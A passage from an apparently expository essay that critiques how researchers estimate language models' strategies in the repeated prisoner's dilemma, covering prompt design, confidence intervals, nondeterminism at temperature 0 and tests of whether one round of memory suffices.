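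A model gains nothing by reciprocating against these opponents, because defecting in every round always scores highest against a random player. Llama 3's behaviour might therefore be a response to its opponent's randomness, continued retaliation for earlier defections, or a mixture of both.

### How much history to show

Before the main experiment, Fontana and colleagues tested how many past rounds to put in the prompt. They had Llama 2 play against an opponent that always defected. When the prompt included the whole history, the model switched to defection within about five to ten rounds, but its cooperation then rose again and was complete after round 50. When the prompt included only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting to the end. The other two models behaved much the same with either prompt.

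After being exploited, Llama 2 mostly switched to defection early in the game but repeatedly cooperated late in the game. A single estimate of pCD would average the two responses and not accurately describe either. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 generally preferred positive words and had trouble using long prompts.

They chose ten rounds for the rest of their experiments because it led the model to defect against a constant defector, which they considered logical. This is a reasonable way to find a prompt that the model understands, but it also favours set-ups in which the model looks strategic. Someone who gave Llama 2 the full history would have seen a player that is much easier to exploit.

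### Trained classifiers

A researcher can also train a program to recognise strategies from examples. Huynh, Duy-Minh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* for 12,000 ten-round games, each between two copies of the same model. They used six models and five languages, told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish, and multiplied the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

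Researchers trained a neural network on simulated games played by four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. The players faced random opponents and made errors in either 0% or 5% of their moves. The network identified the strategy in 98.5% of new games of the same kind. Its accuracy fell to 93.6% when players made errors in 10% of their moves, and to 81.1% when they made errors in 20%.

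These figures measure how well the network distinguishes the four strategies when the player uses one of them. The network can only output these four labels, so it would also assign one of them to a GRIM player or a Forgiver.

Huynh and colleagues therefore first checked each player's moves against the exact rules. If only one rule fitted all ten moves, they used that label. If several fitted, they used the network to choose among them, and if none fitted, they relied on the network alone.

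| Label | Players | One rule fits | Several fit | None fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 11,312 | 23.6% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| Tit-for-tat | 2,277 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2,972 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 97.1% |
| Always defect | 7,439 | 35.6% | 0.0% | 64.4% |

About 60% of the records fit none of the four rules. Nearly all the players labeled "tit-for-tat" broke its rule at least once, so the label means only that their play resembled tit-for-tat more than the alternatives. Huynh and colleagues draw the same conclusion and don't claim that any model was running tit-for-tat.

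### What unbroken cooperation leaves open

In most of the records that fit several rules, both players cooperated in every round. As Huynh and colleagues point out, such a record fits always cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift equally well. The three rules differ only in what they do after a defection.

No classifier can distinguish the three strategies when a record shows only ten rounds of mutual cooperation. The network labelled nearly all of these records "always cooperate", but the three strategies would produce them equally often in its training games, so the moves give no basis for that choice. The labelling adds about 4,200 players to the "always cooperate" group who might just as well have been ready to retaliate.

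A record of unbroken mutual cooperation tests only p0 and pCC. Eight of the deterministic strategies have both equal to 1, including GRIM, Forgiver and a Repeat player who opens with cooperation, so all eight fit the record. Some of them would retaliate against a defector and others wouldn't, so even a long record doesn't show whether the cooperation would survive an opponent who tried to exploit it.

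Summary measures can give different strategies the same score. Fontana and colleagues score players on how "emulative" they are, meaning how often they copy the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat gets the maximum score of 1, and so does a player who always cooperates with an opponent who always cooperates.

### An own-move effect that pooling can create

Huynh and colleagues also counted the four conditional frequencies and split them into a partner effect, an own-move effect and an interaction. The own-move effect was larger than the partner effect in all five models in their main text. The partner effect was negative for one of them, Qwen3 235B.

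They calculated these effects from groups of games that shared a model, a language and a payoff scale but mixed the "cooperative" and "selfish" instructions. Qwen cooperated in 7.2% of its moves when told it was cooperative, and in 79.8% when told it was selfish. The researchers suspect that the prompt, which presents the prisoner's dilemma as a story about two suspects, left it unclear whether "cooperative" meant helping the other suspect or the authorities.

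Suppose that Qwen had cooperated at these two rates, ignoring all past moves. In the pooled record, it would still cooperate after 74% of its own cooperative moves and 20% of its own defections, because most of the cooperative moves would come from the players told to be selfish. The own-move effect would then be 0.54, even though Qwen was not responding to the past. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from pooling players with different instructions, and calculating the frequencies separately for each instruction would show how much.

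### Why a cooperation rate is not a strategy

Many studies report only how often a model cooperates. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026) compares 25 models from seven developers this way and finds rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The games include several versions of the prisoner's dilemma and related games such as sharing the cost of a public good. Most games last ten rounds, and the prompt states the number of rounds and gives the full history. The option labels and their order vary at random, so a preference for one letter can't explain the results.

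For some models, the paper also gives the rate of cooperation after the opponent's last move.

| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

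A player who cooperated at random 71.5% of the time would have the same overall cooperation rate as Claude Opus 4.6. But an opponent could defect against the random player without provoking retaliation, whereas Claude would retaliate almost every time.

Leaving aside opening moves, the overall rate is an average of the other two columns, weighted by how often the opponents cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6's rates imply that its opponents cooperated in about 76% of rounds. If they had cooperated half the time and the rates in the other two columns had stayed the same, its overall rate would have been about 49%. GPT-5 Nano's overall rate would have stayed between 1% and about 2% against any opponents. The comparison is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperates, but the size of the gap between the two models depends partly on who they played.

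The opponents also weren't the same for all 25 models. Sixteen, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and always defect. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. This difference may also affect the trends the paper reports across generations, though it is unlikely to explain the largest ones. OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

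The two conditional rates improve on the overall rate, but they still ignore the model's own last move. The paper describes Gemini 3 Flash as a grudge-holder, similar to GRIM, because it cooperated after only 0.3% of its opponent's defections. Tit-for-tat also never cooperates right after an opponent's defection. It differs from GRIM in cooperating after DC, but the rate of cooperation after an opponent's cooperation combines DC with CC.

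Llama 3.3 70B cooperated after 14.3% of its opponents' cooperative moves and 22.2% of their defections, a pattern the paper calls anti-reciprocal. A player who ignores the opponent's moves could produce nearly the same rates. Suppose a player cooperates after half of their own cooperative moves and a tenth of their own defections. If they cooperated in 11% of the rounds where the opponent cooperated and 30% of those where the opponent defected, they would cooperate after about 14% of the opponent's cooperative moves and 22% of the opponent's defections. Publishing the cooperation rate after each of the four combinations of the two players' moves would show whether Llama's pattern comes from its opponents' moves or its own.

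An overall rate also combines different stages of a game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of games in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of games in the tenth.

### Opponents that produce every outcome

A good test needs opponents who sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect, whether the model cooperates or defects. The simplest such opponent tosses a coin each round, but a model may notice the randomness and start defecting all the time.

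Another option is to use Akin's two test opponents for partner strategies: a constant defector, and a player who opens with cooperation and then defects only after mutual cooperation. A tit-for-tat player reaches CD and then DD against the constant defector, and cycles through CC, CD and DC against the other opponent. GRIM, Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift also reach all four outcomes across the two opponents. GRIM reaches CD only once in each game, so many short games are more useful than a few long ones.

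If a player never defects, DC and DD never occur, whatever the opponent does. To learn what such a player does after them, a researcher has to reverse some of the player's moves at random and show the reversed moves in the history as if the player had made them. The researcher should also report whether the prompt mentions the reversals, since knowing about them can change how a model plays.

Reversing moves is a slow way to collect data. If 10% of a constant cooperator's moves are reversed and the opponent chooses each move by coin toss, DC and DD each make up 5% of rounds. It would take about 1,000 rounds to reach each of them 50 times, which is the number of calls Pal and colleagues used for each question.

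## How precise the estimates are

An estimate based on 50 answers per outcome can be off by more than ten percentage points. Even if all 50 answers are to cooperate, the true rate of defection may be slightly above zero, and in a long game a small rate can matter a lot.

### Confidence intervals

The standard measure of this uncertainty is a confidence interval. Suppose that each of n answers is an independent draw, with the same probability p of being cooperative. The chance of exactly k cooperative answers then follows the binomial formula:

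n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the value of p at which the chance of k or more cooperative answers is 2.5%. The upper end is the value at which the chance of k or fewer is 2.5%. If many researchers calculated intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true probability.

When all n answers are cooperative, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from L to 1, where L^n = 0.025. For 50 answers, L is 0.025^(1/50), or about 0.93.

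| Observation | Cooperative answers | Estimate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five models after CC | 50 of 50 | 1 | 0.93 to 1 |
| GPT-5 after DC | 27 of 50 | 0.54 | 0.39 to 0.68 |
| Gemini after DD | 21 of 50 | 0.42 | 0.28 to 0.57 |
| Llama after CD | 13 of 50 | 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| GPT-4o mini after CD | 1 of 6 (inferred) | 0.167 | 0.004 to 0.64 |

The first four rows use the baseline data from Pal and colleagues. Their paper reports Wilson intervals, an approximation that gives nearly the same values for 50 calls.

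The count in the last row is inferred from Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with a 75% chance of stopping, and it doesn't fit everything they report. An overall cooperation rate of 95.7% in 194 moves implies about eight defections, but they mention five retaliations. Two cooperative moves in 12 visits would also give 0.167, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.48. With either count, the model may have retaliated almost every time or forgiven about half the time.

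Some of the strategy names are also uncertain because the intervals are wide. GPT-5 is closer to Forgiver (pDC = 1) if its pDC is above 0.5 and closer to win-stay lose-shift (pDC = 0) if it is below, but the interval extends well to both sides of 0.5. Comparisons between models can be just as uncertain. After mutual defection, Llama cooperated in 28 calls and Gemini in 21, but two players who each had a 50% chance of cooperating would differ by at least 7 calls about one time in five.

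The interval narrows slowly as the number of calls grows, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. For a probability near 0.5, 50 calls give a margin of about 14 percentage points either way, and reducing it to five points takes about 385 calls.

### What a 1% slip can do

A GRIM player with a true pCC of 0.99 instead of 1 has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of giving 50 cooperative answers in 50 calls. Most such players would therefore look like perfect GRIM players.

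In a game, both continue to cooperate after a CC round with probability 0.99² = 0.9801. After the first defection, neither ever cooperates again. If both open with cooperation and the stopping probability is 0.01, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation is

vCC = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9801) ≈ 0.34

Each player averages 1.68 points a round instead of 3. In an endless game, one of them eventually defects, so the long-run share of mutual cooperation is zero.

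At the lower end of the interval, where pCC is 0.93, the two players would both cooperate in only 7% of rounds in a game expected to last 100 rounds. Fifty cooperative answers in 50 calls are therefore compatible with mutual cooperation in anywhere from 7% to 100% of rounds.

The harm from a slip depends on the strategy's other responses. In the table, each model's baseline strategy, with pCC lowered to 0.99, plays against a copy of itself.

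| Model | Mutual cooperation, 100 expected rounds | Payoff, 100 expected rounds | Payoff, endless game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34% | 2.67 | 2.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 2.76 | 2.78 |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 2.96 | 2.96 |

Mutual cooperation breaks down as often between two copies of Claude's strategy, Forgiver, as between two copies of GPT-4o's, GRIM, but the Forgivers then take turns exploiting each other, scoring an average of 2.5 points a round. Two copies of GPT-5 return to mutual cooperation because a player who has just exploited the other defects again about half the time. This leads to mutual defection, after which both cooperate.

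A rate of 0.99 is realistic. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments with a 10% or 25% chance of stopping, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku continued mutual cooperation 98.1% to 99.6% of the time. These models are smaller than most of the five that Pal and colleagues tested, and they ran at settings that allow more randomness.

### Partner labels

A partner strategy needs a pCC of exactly 1. If GRIM's pCC is lowered to 0.99, it isn't even a Nash equilibrium against itself. At a stopping probability of 0.01, a copy of this altered strategy earns 1.68 points a round against it, while standard GRIM, which never defects first, earns 2.00.

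Pal and colleagues note that partners have "measure zero" among memory-one strategies, so a strategy drawn at random has zero probability of being one, and that the models arrive at them anyway. But 50 calls can't distinguish a partner from a strategy that comes close. Even if a player's pCC were drawn at random from 0 to 1, the player would give 50 cooperative answers in 50 calls about 2% of the time. The data show that all five models nearly always continue mutual cooperation under this prompt. Their estimated vectors fit the definition of a partner, but this doesn't prove that the models themselves do.

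Combining experiments narrows the interval for pCC, but no finite number of calls can show that pCC is exactly 1. GPT-4o cooperated after mutual cooperation in all 800 calls across the baseline, the four stopping probabilities and the eleven payoff settings. If its pCC was the same in all 16 experiments, the lower end of the interval rises to 0.995. Two GRIM players with a pCC of 0.995 would still cooperate with each other in only about half the rounds of a game with 100 expected rounds.

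### What the probability refers to

In theory, a memory-one player draws a move at random each round. "The probability that a language model cooperates" can mean at least three quantities.

One is the probability that the model gives to the answer itself as its next token (a word or piece of a word).

The share of cooperative answers in repeated calls with the same prompt depends on the temperature as well as the model's token probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to L, the cooperative option, and 40% to R. Over many calls it will cooperate about 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 64% at 0.7 and 100% at 0. At temperature 0, 50 cooperative answers show only that L was consistently the more likely token. The interval from 0.93 to 1 doesn't apply to the token probability, which could be 0.6 or 0.9999.

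An interval calculated from one wording of the question is a poor guide to how often the model cooperates across different reasonable wordings. When Pal and colleagues described mutual defection as having happened in the first round instead of the previous one, Llama's and Gemini's answers changed so much that each model's intervals for the two wordings don't overlap. But repeating exactly the same question made little difference. The first-round prompt appeared unchanged in two experiments, and Gemini cooperated 41 times in one and 45 in the other, a gap that chance easily explains. The other four models cooperated 50 times in both.

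The distinction affects payoff calculations. Suppose a model plays GRIM under half the wordings and Forgiver under the other half. Its average vector is (1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5), and a player using that vector would cooperate in a third of rounds against a constant defector in an endless game. But each game uses only one wording, so the model's long-run cooperation rate would be zero in the GRIM games and one half in the Forgiver games, for an average of a quarter. A researcher should therefore calculate the result for each wording first and then average the results.

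### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In another test, adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

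Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, disputes the common assumption that the order varies mainly because the processors in a graphics chip finish their work at unpredictable times. Its researchers repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got identical results every time.

They trace most of the variation to other people's use of the service. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and its programs may split up and order the additions differently depending on the batch size. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see or control. Two identical requests can therefore give slightly different token probabilities, although the server would repeat its results exactly if it received the same batch again.

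In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these differences directly. They used open-weight models, whose parameters are public, on four kinds of chip, and ran each test question 50 times in batches with other questions. For about 90% of the token probabilities they tracked, the highest and lowest values across the 50 runs differed by less than 0.01%. For about 1%, the gap reached 5%. Larger batches produced more variation, but the choice of model or chip made little difference.

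The variation was small for probabilities near 0 or 1 and much larger between about 0.1 and 0.9. The reason is the way a model turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. With only two possible answers, whose logits are zL and zR, the probability of L is

P(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(zL − zR)))

A small change δ in the difference between the logits changes P(L) by about P(L) × (1 − P(L)) × δ. This is 0.25δ when P(L) is 0.5, but only about 0.01δ when it is 0.99. A shift of 0.1 would therefore raise P(L) from 0.5 to about 0.525, or from 0.99 to about 0.991.

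At temperature 0, a change this small can alter the answer only if L and R are almost tied. This could explain the 13 cooperative answers that Llama gave after being exploited. Its token probability for L may have been just below 0.5, not 0.26, with rounding changing the answer to L in about a quarter of calls. At temperature 1, the same model might then cooperate almost half the time. The evidence for this is indirect, because Fu and colleagues tested models with at most 12 billion parameters, each on a single chip. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion, and they caution that models running on several chips may vary more.

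*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may also replace the version behind a model's name without announcing it. OpenAI warns that identical requests can give slightly different results over time, and includes a "system fingerprint" with its answers to help users notice changes.

### Fifty calls may not be 50 draws

Repeated calls at temperature 0 don't meet the assumptions behind the binomial interval. Calls sent within the same few minutes may reach the same server under a similar load, so their answers can agree for reasons unrelated to the model's strategy. Calls sent the next day might give a different mix of answers. If the system were perfectly repeatable, all 50 answers would be identical and contain no more information than one.

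Fixing the seed doesn't make the calls independent draws. A seed determines the random numbers a program uses to choose tokens, so calls with the same seed and the same token probabilities repeat the same draw. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only this part of the randomness, not changes caused by batches. Pal and colleagues used the seed 42 for Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5. For Claude and Llama, they instead set the temperature to 0 and excluded all but the most likely tokens.

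GPT-5 differs because users can't set its temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). Its 27 cooperative answers after DC may be closer to ordinary random draws, unless the fixed seed made the calls more alike. The paper also shows that stable averages can hide changes in individual answers. Across three runs of the same 43 tasks, GPT-5's overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid answers changed for ten tasks.

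### Reading the token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, and anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Llama can read them from its output. For a one-letter answer, the researcher divides the probability of L by the sum of the probabilities of L and R. The total for each letter should include variants, such as a lower-case l or an L after a space.

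A single call that returns token probabilities can distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.9999, whereas counting answers at temperature 1 would take hundreds of calls. Rounding still adds some noise, but results from Fu and colleagues suggest that this noise is smallest near 0 and 1, where counting is least informative. They also propose using the probabilities from a single run to estimate how much repeated answers are likely to vary.

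The method is much harder to use when a model reasons before it answers. By the time the reasoning ends with a decision to cooperate, the probability of L is probably close to 1, but a different line of reasoning could have ended with R. The model's overall probability is an average over all the lines of reasoning r that it might have written:

P(L) = Σ P(r) × P(L | r)

Nobody can list every chain of reasoning a model could produce before answering. A researcher can generate many and average their final probabilities, but if each probability is near 0 or 1, this amounts to counting answers. If the provider hides the reasoning, as OpenAI does with GPT-5, outsiders can't read its token probabilities either.

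Reasoning also adds points at which rounding can change the result. A single different word can change everything after it, and Fu and colleagues note that longer answers are therefore more exposed. If each of 1,000 tokens had a 0.1% chance of changing, 63% of the texts would differ somewhere. The same problem affects Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, where the models wrote an explanation before each move.

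### A sounder procedure

A researcher should first decide which of these probabilities to estimate. To predict how a particular program will behave, the researcher should use that program's prompt, temperature and model version. To describe the model more generally, the researcher should use several prompt wordings and treat them as part of the sample.

Pal and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Phelps and Russell took a similar approach with GPT-3.5. For each of 15 role descriptions, Phelps and Russell drew 30 random combinations of features such as the names of the options, the partner's pronouns and whether the model had to explain its choice. This gave them 450 simulated participants.

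Each wording should also appear with the labels counterbalanced. In half the prompts L is the cooperative option and in half it is R, and each option comes first equally often. If a is the cooperation rate when L means cooperation and b is the rate when R does, then

cooperation = (a + b) / 2

preference for L = (a − b) / 2

A model that always picks L has an a of 1 and a b of 0. Its cooperation rate is 0.5 and its preference for L is 0.5, the maximum, so the researcher can see that its answers are unrelated to cooperation.

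Ten wordings, each in four versions, make 40 prompts for each of the five situations. At five calls per prompt, that is 1,000 calls per model, four times as many as in Pal and colleagues' baseline. Sending the prompts in random order over several days, with a different seed for each call or no seed, makes it less likely that one busy period or one model version will skew the result. The researcher should record the date and any version information.

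The interval then has to allow for answers to the same wording being alike. If each of m answers to a wording has a correlation of ρ with the others, n answers are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten wordings, 50 calls each and a correlation of 0.5, 500 calls are worth about 20.

A cluster bootstrap estimates a 95% interval for each probability without a formula. A computer draws ten wordings at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates all five probabilities from every answer to the wordings it drew. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results for each probability is the interval. The method fails when every answer is the same, because every repetition then gives the same estimate and the interval has no width. A cautious alternative is to count each wording as one observation. If all ten wordings produce cooperation,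 the exact 95% interval is 0.69 to 1, much wider than if the 500 answers were treated as independent.

For recorded play, the computer should draw whole games instead of wordings. A true memory-one player's moves after a given outcome are independent, so drawing whole games gives about the same result as drawing single moves. But if a model is given the full history, an early event may affect its moves for the rest of the game. In that case, 100 moves from three games contain far less information than 100 moves from 100 games. Resampling cannot produce an estimate for an outcome that never occurred.

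### From uncertain probabilities to uncertain payoffs

The last step is to calculate the payoffs for each simulated set of probabilities, not only for the best estimate. Llama's baseline answers give a simple example if we treat the 50 calls as independent. After k cooperative answers in n calls, a standard way to simulate the probability of cooperation is to draw it from a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. This assumes that all values were equally plausible before we saw the data.

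In an endless game against a constant defector, Llama's estimated strategy cooperates in about 43% of rounds. Given the uncertainty in pCD and pDD, the rate could be roughly 36% to 50%. The defector would then earn between about 2.4 and 3.0 points a round, and the top of that range is as much as each player earns from mutual cooperation.

The same draws can test Llama's partner label. If pCC is fixed at exactly 1, about 90% of them meet the other two conditions for a partner in an endless game. The rest fail mainly because pCD is too high. With a pDC of 0.98, Llama can forgive at most 35% of defections and still be a partner, but the interval for pCD reaches 40%.

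If the simulation also draws pCC, none of the strategies is a partner, because no draw is exactly 1. The label "partner" is therefore a poor summary of uncertain data. It would be more useful to report how often two copies of a strategy cooperate in a game of a stated length, and how much an opponent could gain by playing differently, with an interval for each. These quantities change gradually when pCC falls from 1 to 0.999, as long as the game has a fixed expected length.

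## Whether one round of memory is enough

A memory-one description assumes that once you know how the last round ended, earlier rounds don't help you predict the player's next move. If a player cooperates after 30% of CD rounds, that rate should be the same whether the other player has just defected for the first time or for the tenth time in a row. A researcher can test this assumption using the player's moves.

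### Comparing the same outcome after different pasts

The test holds the last round's outcome fixed and compares what the player did next after different outcomes in the round before it. Suppose a player's record has 60 rounds that ended in CD and were followed by another round. The round before was CC in 40 of them and CD in the other 20.

| Last two rounds | Visits | Cooperative next moves | Share |
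|---|---|---|---|
| CC, then CD | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| CD, then CD | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Both together | 60 | 24 | 40% |

The player seems to forgive a first defection more readily than a second, but the gap could be luck. A likelihood-ratio test measures how much more probable the record becomes when each history gets its own probability of cooperation. The logarithms of the two likelihoods are

one probability: 24 ln 0.4 + 36 ln 0.6 ≈ −40.38

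two probabilities: 20 ln 0.5 + 20 ln 0.5 + 4 ln 0.2 + 16 ln 0.8 ≈ −37.73

The test statistic is twice the difference, or 5.29. If the earlier round had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 5.29 about 2% of the time. So this record is evidence against one round of memory being enough.

An information criterion is an alternative to the test. Extra probabilities can only improve the fit, so the criterion includes a penalty for each one. In the Akaike criterion (AIC), the penalty is 2 points. In the Bayesian criterion (BIC), it is the logarithm of the number of moves, which is 4.09 here. The improvement of 5.29 is larger than either penalty, so the model with two probabilities is better by both criteria.

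The same comparison can be made for all four last outcomes at once. Each can follow four possible earlier outcomes, so the longer description has 16 response probabilities instead of 4. The 5% threshold for the 12 extra probabilities is 21.0, and the AIC penalty is 24.

### Players who only seem to remember more

A record that pools several players can fail this test even if none of them remembers anything. For example, suppose one player cooperates 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, both ignoring the past, and each faces a partner who always cooperates. A record that pools 100 three-round stretches from each player can fail the test.

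On average, 82 of these 200 stretches begin with CC and then CC, and the player cooperates next in 73 of them, or 89%. Another 18 begin with DC and then CC, and the player cooperates next in 9 of them, or 50%. The rates differ even though the last outcome is the same, because two cooperative moves in a row almost certainly came from the cooperative player, while a defection followed by cooperation could have come from either player. Neither player has any memory, yet the test statistic is about 12.6, far above the threshold of 3.84.

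This can happen whenever a researcher pools people, or pools a model's games across different prompts. A player who changes during the game, for instance by learning, can produce the same pattern. If there are enough moves, the researcher can avoid the pooling problem by testing each player and prompt separately. If not, the researcher can fit a mixture of memory-one types and see whether it explains the record better than a single type with a longer memory.

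Elicitation avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the history and puts it in the prompt, so any difference between the answers must come from the text.

### Asking five models about two rounds

Pal and colleagues extended their questions to cover two rounds of memory. A two-round strategy needs 21 probabilities: one for the first round, four for the second, and 16 for later rounds, one for each pair of consecutive outcomes. They made 50 calls for each probability, or 1,050 per model, and used the usual payoffs.

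The table shows how many of the 50 answers were cooperative for each pair of outcomes in later rounds. A memory-one player would have roughly equal numbers in the four rows with the same last-round outcome.

| Last round | Round before | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | CC | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| CC | CD | 0 | 47 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
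| CC | DC | 50 | 48 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| CC | DD | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| CD | CC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| CD | CD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | DC | 0 | 2 | 0 | 46 | 50 |
| CD | DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50 |
| DC | CC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 50 |
| DC | CD | 50 | 3 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| DC | DC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| DC | DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 50 |
| DD | CC | 50 | 29 | 4 | 48 | 50 |
| DD | CD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 50 |
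| DD | DC | 50 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 50 |
| DD | DD | 50 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 50 |

Claude's answers violate the assumption most clearly. After mutual cooperation, it cooperated in all 50 calls, unless the other agent had exploited it in the round before that, in which case it defected in all 50. No single value of pCC can describe this behavior. In a game without errors, though, Claude would never reach mutual cooperation right after being exploited, because it defected in every call in which it had just been exploited.

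Claude's answers after DC matter more in practice. When Claude had defected right after being exploited, and the other agent had cooperated, it went back to cooperating. When it had defected without provocation, after mutual cooperation, it defected again. These two-round answers suggest that in later rounds Claude stops defecting once it has retaliated, but shows no remorse for an unprovoked defection. Oddly, it does cooperate after an unprovoked defection in round one. It did so in all 50 calls of the one-round experiment, which looks like remorse.

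The paper's main text describes Llama in two incompatible ways. It first lists Llama among the models that always defect after being exploited, then says that Llama cooperates unless the other agent has exploited it twice in a row. The supplementary tables support the second description. Gemini, with 2 cooperative answers in 200, seems to belong on the list instead of Llama.

The likelihood-ratio statistic for each model compares the 16 probabilities with four pooled ones:

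| Model | Test statistic |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 675 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 348 |
| GPT-5 | 312 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 119 |
| GPT-4o | 32 |

With 800 answers per model, the BIC penalty for 12 extra probabilities is about 80. Four of the models have statistics well above that. GPT-4o's statistic is above the AIC penalty of 24 but well below the BIC penalty, so AIC favors adding the extra probabilities for GPT-4o and BIC does not. Most of its statistic comes from seven defections after a history that GPT-4o would not produce itself.

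The statistics overstate the evidence because they assume independent answers, and answers from repeated calls at temperature 0 are not independent. This hardly matters for Claude, because its answers switch from 50 out of 50 to none.

The wording of the prompts is a bigger worry. If a model treated the one-round question as covering all possible pasts, its answer should fall between its two-round answers. Llama cooperated after mutual defection in 28 of 50 calls when the prompt mentioned one round, but in all 200 when it mentioned two. Adding a round therefore changed something other than the information about that round. The two-round prompt, as the supplement prints it, also assigns both agents the same points for the previous round, which is wrong after CD or DC. This may be only a misprint, but if it isn't, a model that had just been exploited was told that both agents had earned 0.

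### How the predictions change

Whether the second round matters also depends on what the strategy is used to predict. With either set of answers, all five models keep cooperating forever against an opponent who always cooperates, once they have opened with cooperation. The two sets give quite different predictions for a very long game against a constant defector.

| Model | Cooperation, one-round answers | Defector's payoff | Cooperation, two-round answers | Defector's payoff |
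|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 3.00 | 33% | 2.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 2.18 | 0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 3.00 | 33% | 2.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 2.72 | 67% | 3.67 |

Llama is fairly resistant to exploitation on its one-round answers but easily exploited on its two-round answers. Against a player who always defects, the two-round answers make Llama repeat a cycle of cooperating twice and defecting once, so the defector earns 5, 5 and 1 in each cycle.

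Pal and colleagues found that the two-round strategies of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were partners in an almost endless game, while those of Gemini and Llama were not even Nash equilibria. The one-round strategies of all five models had been partners. Llama's two-round strategy fails because a constant defector earns more than 3 points a round against it. Gemini's fails because two copies can end up defecting forever. Gemini opened with defection in 5 of 50 calls, and it never cooperated after two rounds of mutual defection. Two copies therefore reach permanent cooperation only about 81% of the time and average about 2.6 points a round. A player that always opened with cooperation but otherwise played like Gemini would average about 2.8 against it.

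Claude's strategy becomes more robust. On its one-round answers, it stops being a partner as soon as the game has any chance of ending. On its two-round answers, the best an opponent can do by defecting is to earn 5 points and then 0 while Claude retaliates, in place of 3 and 3. With a stopping probability of w, defecting doesn't pay as long as

5 ≤ 3 + 3(1 − w)

which holds up to w = 1/3, the same limit as for tit-for-tat. So the fragility that Claude showed in the one-round analysis may come from the question leaving out the round before.

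### Grudges and beliefs in longer games

The best-known evidence of a language model continuing to punish an earlier defection comes from Akata and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 did not cooperate again in the prisoner's dilemma after a single defection. According to Pal and colleagues, Akata's team had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play ten-round games from six families, with each model playing every other model and itself. GPT-4 did best overall. It still did not return to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when Akata's team renamed the options or described the payoffs as dollars or coins instead of points.

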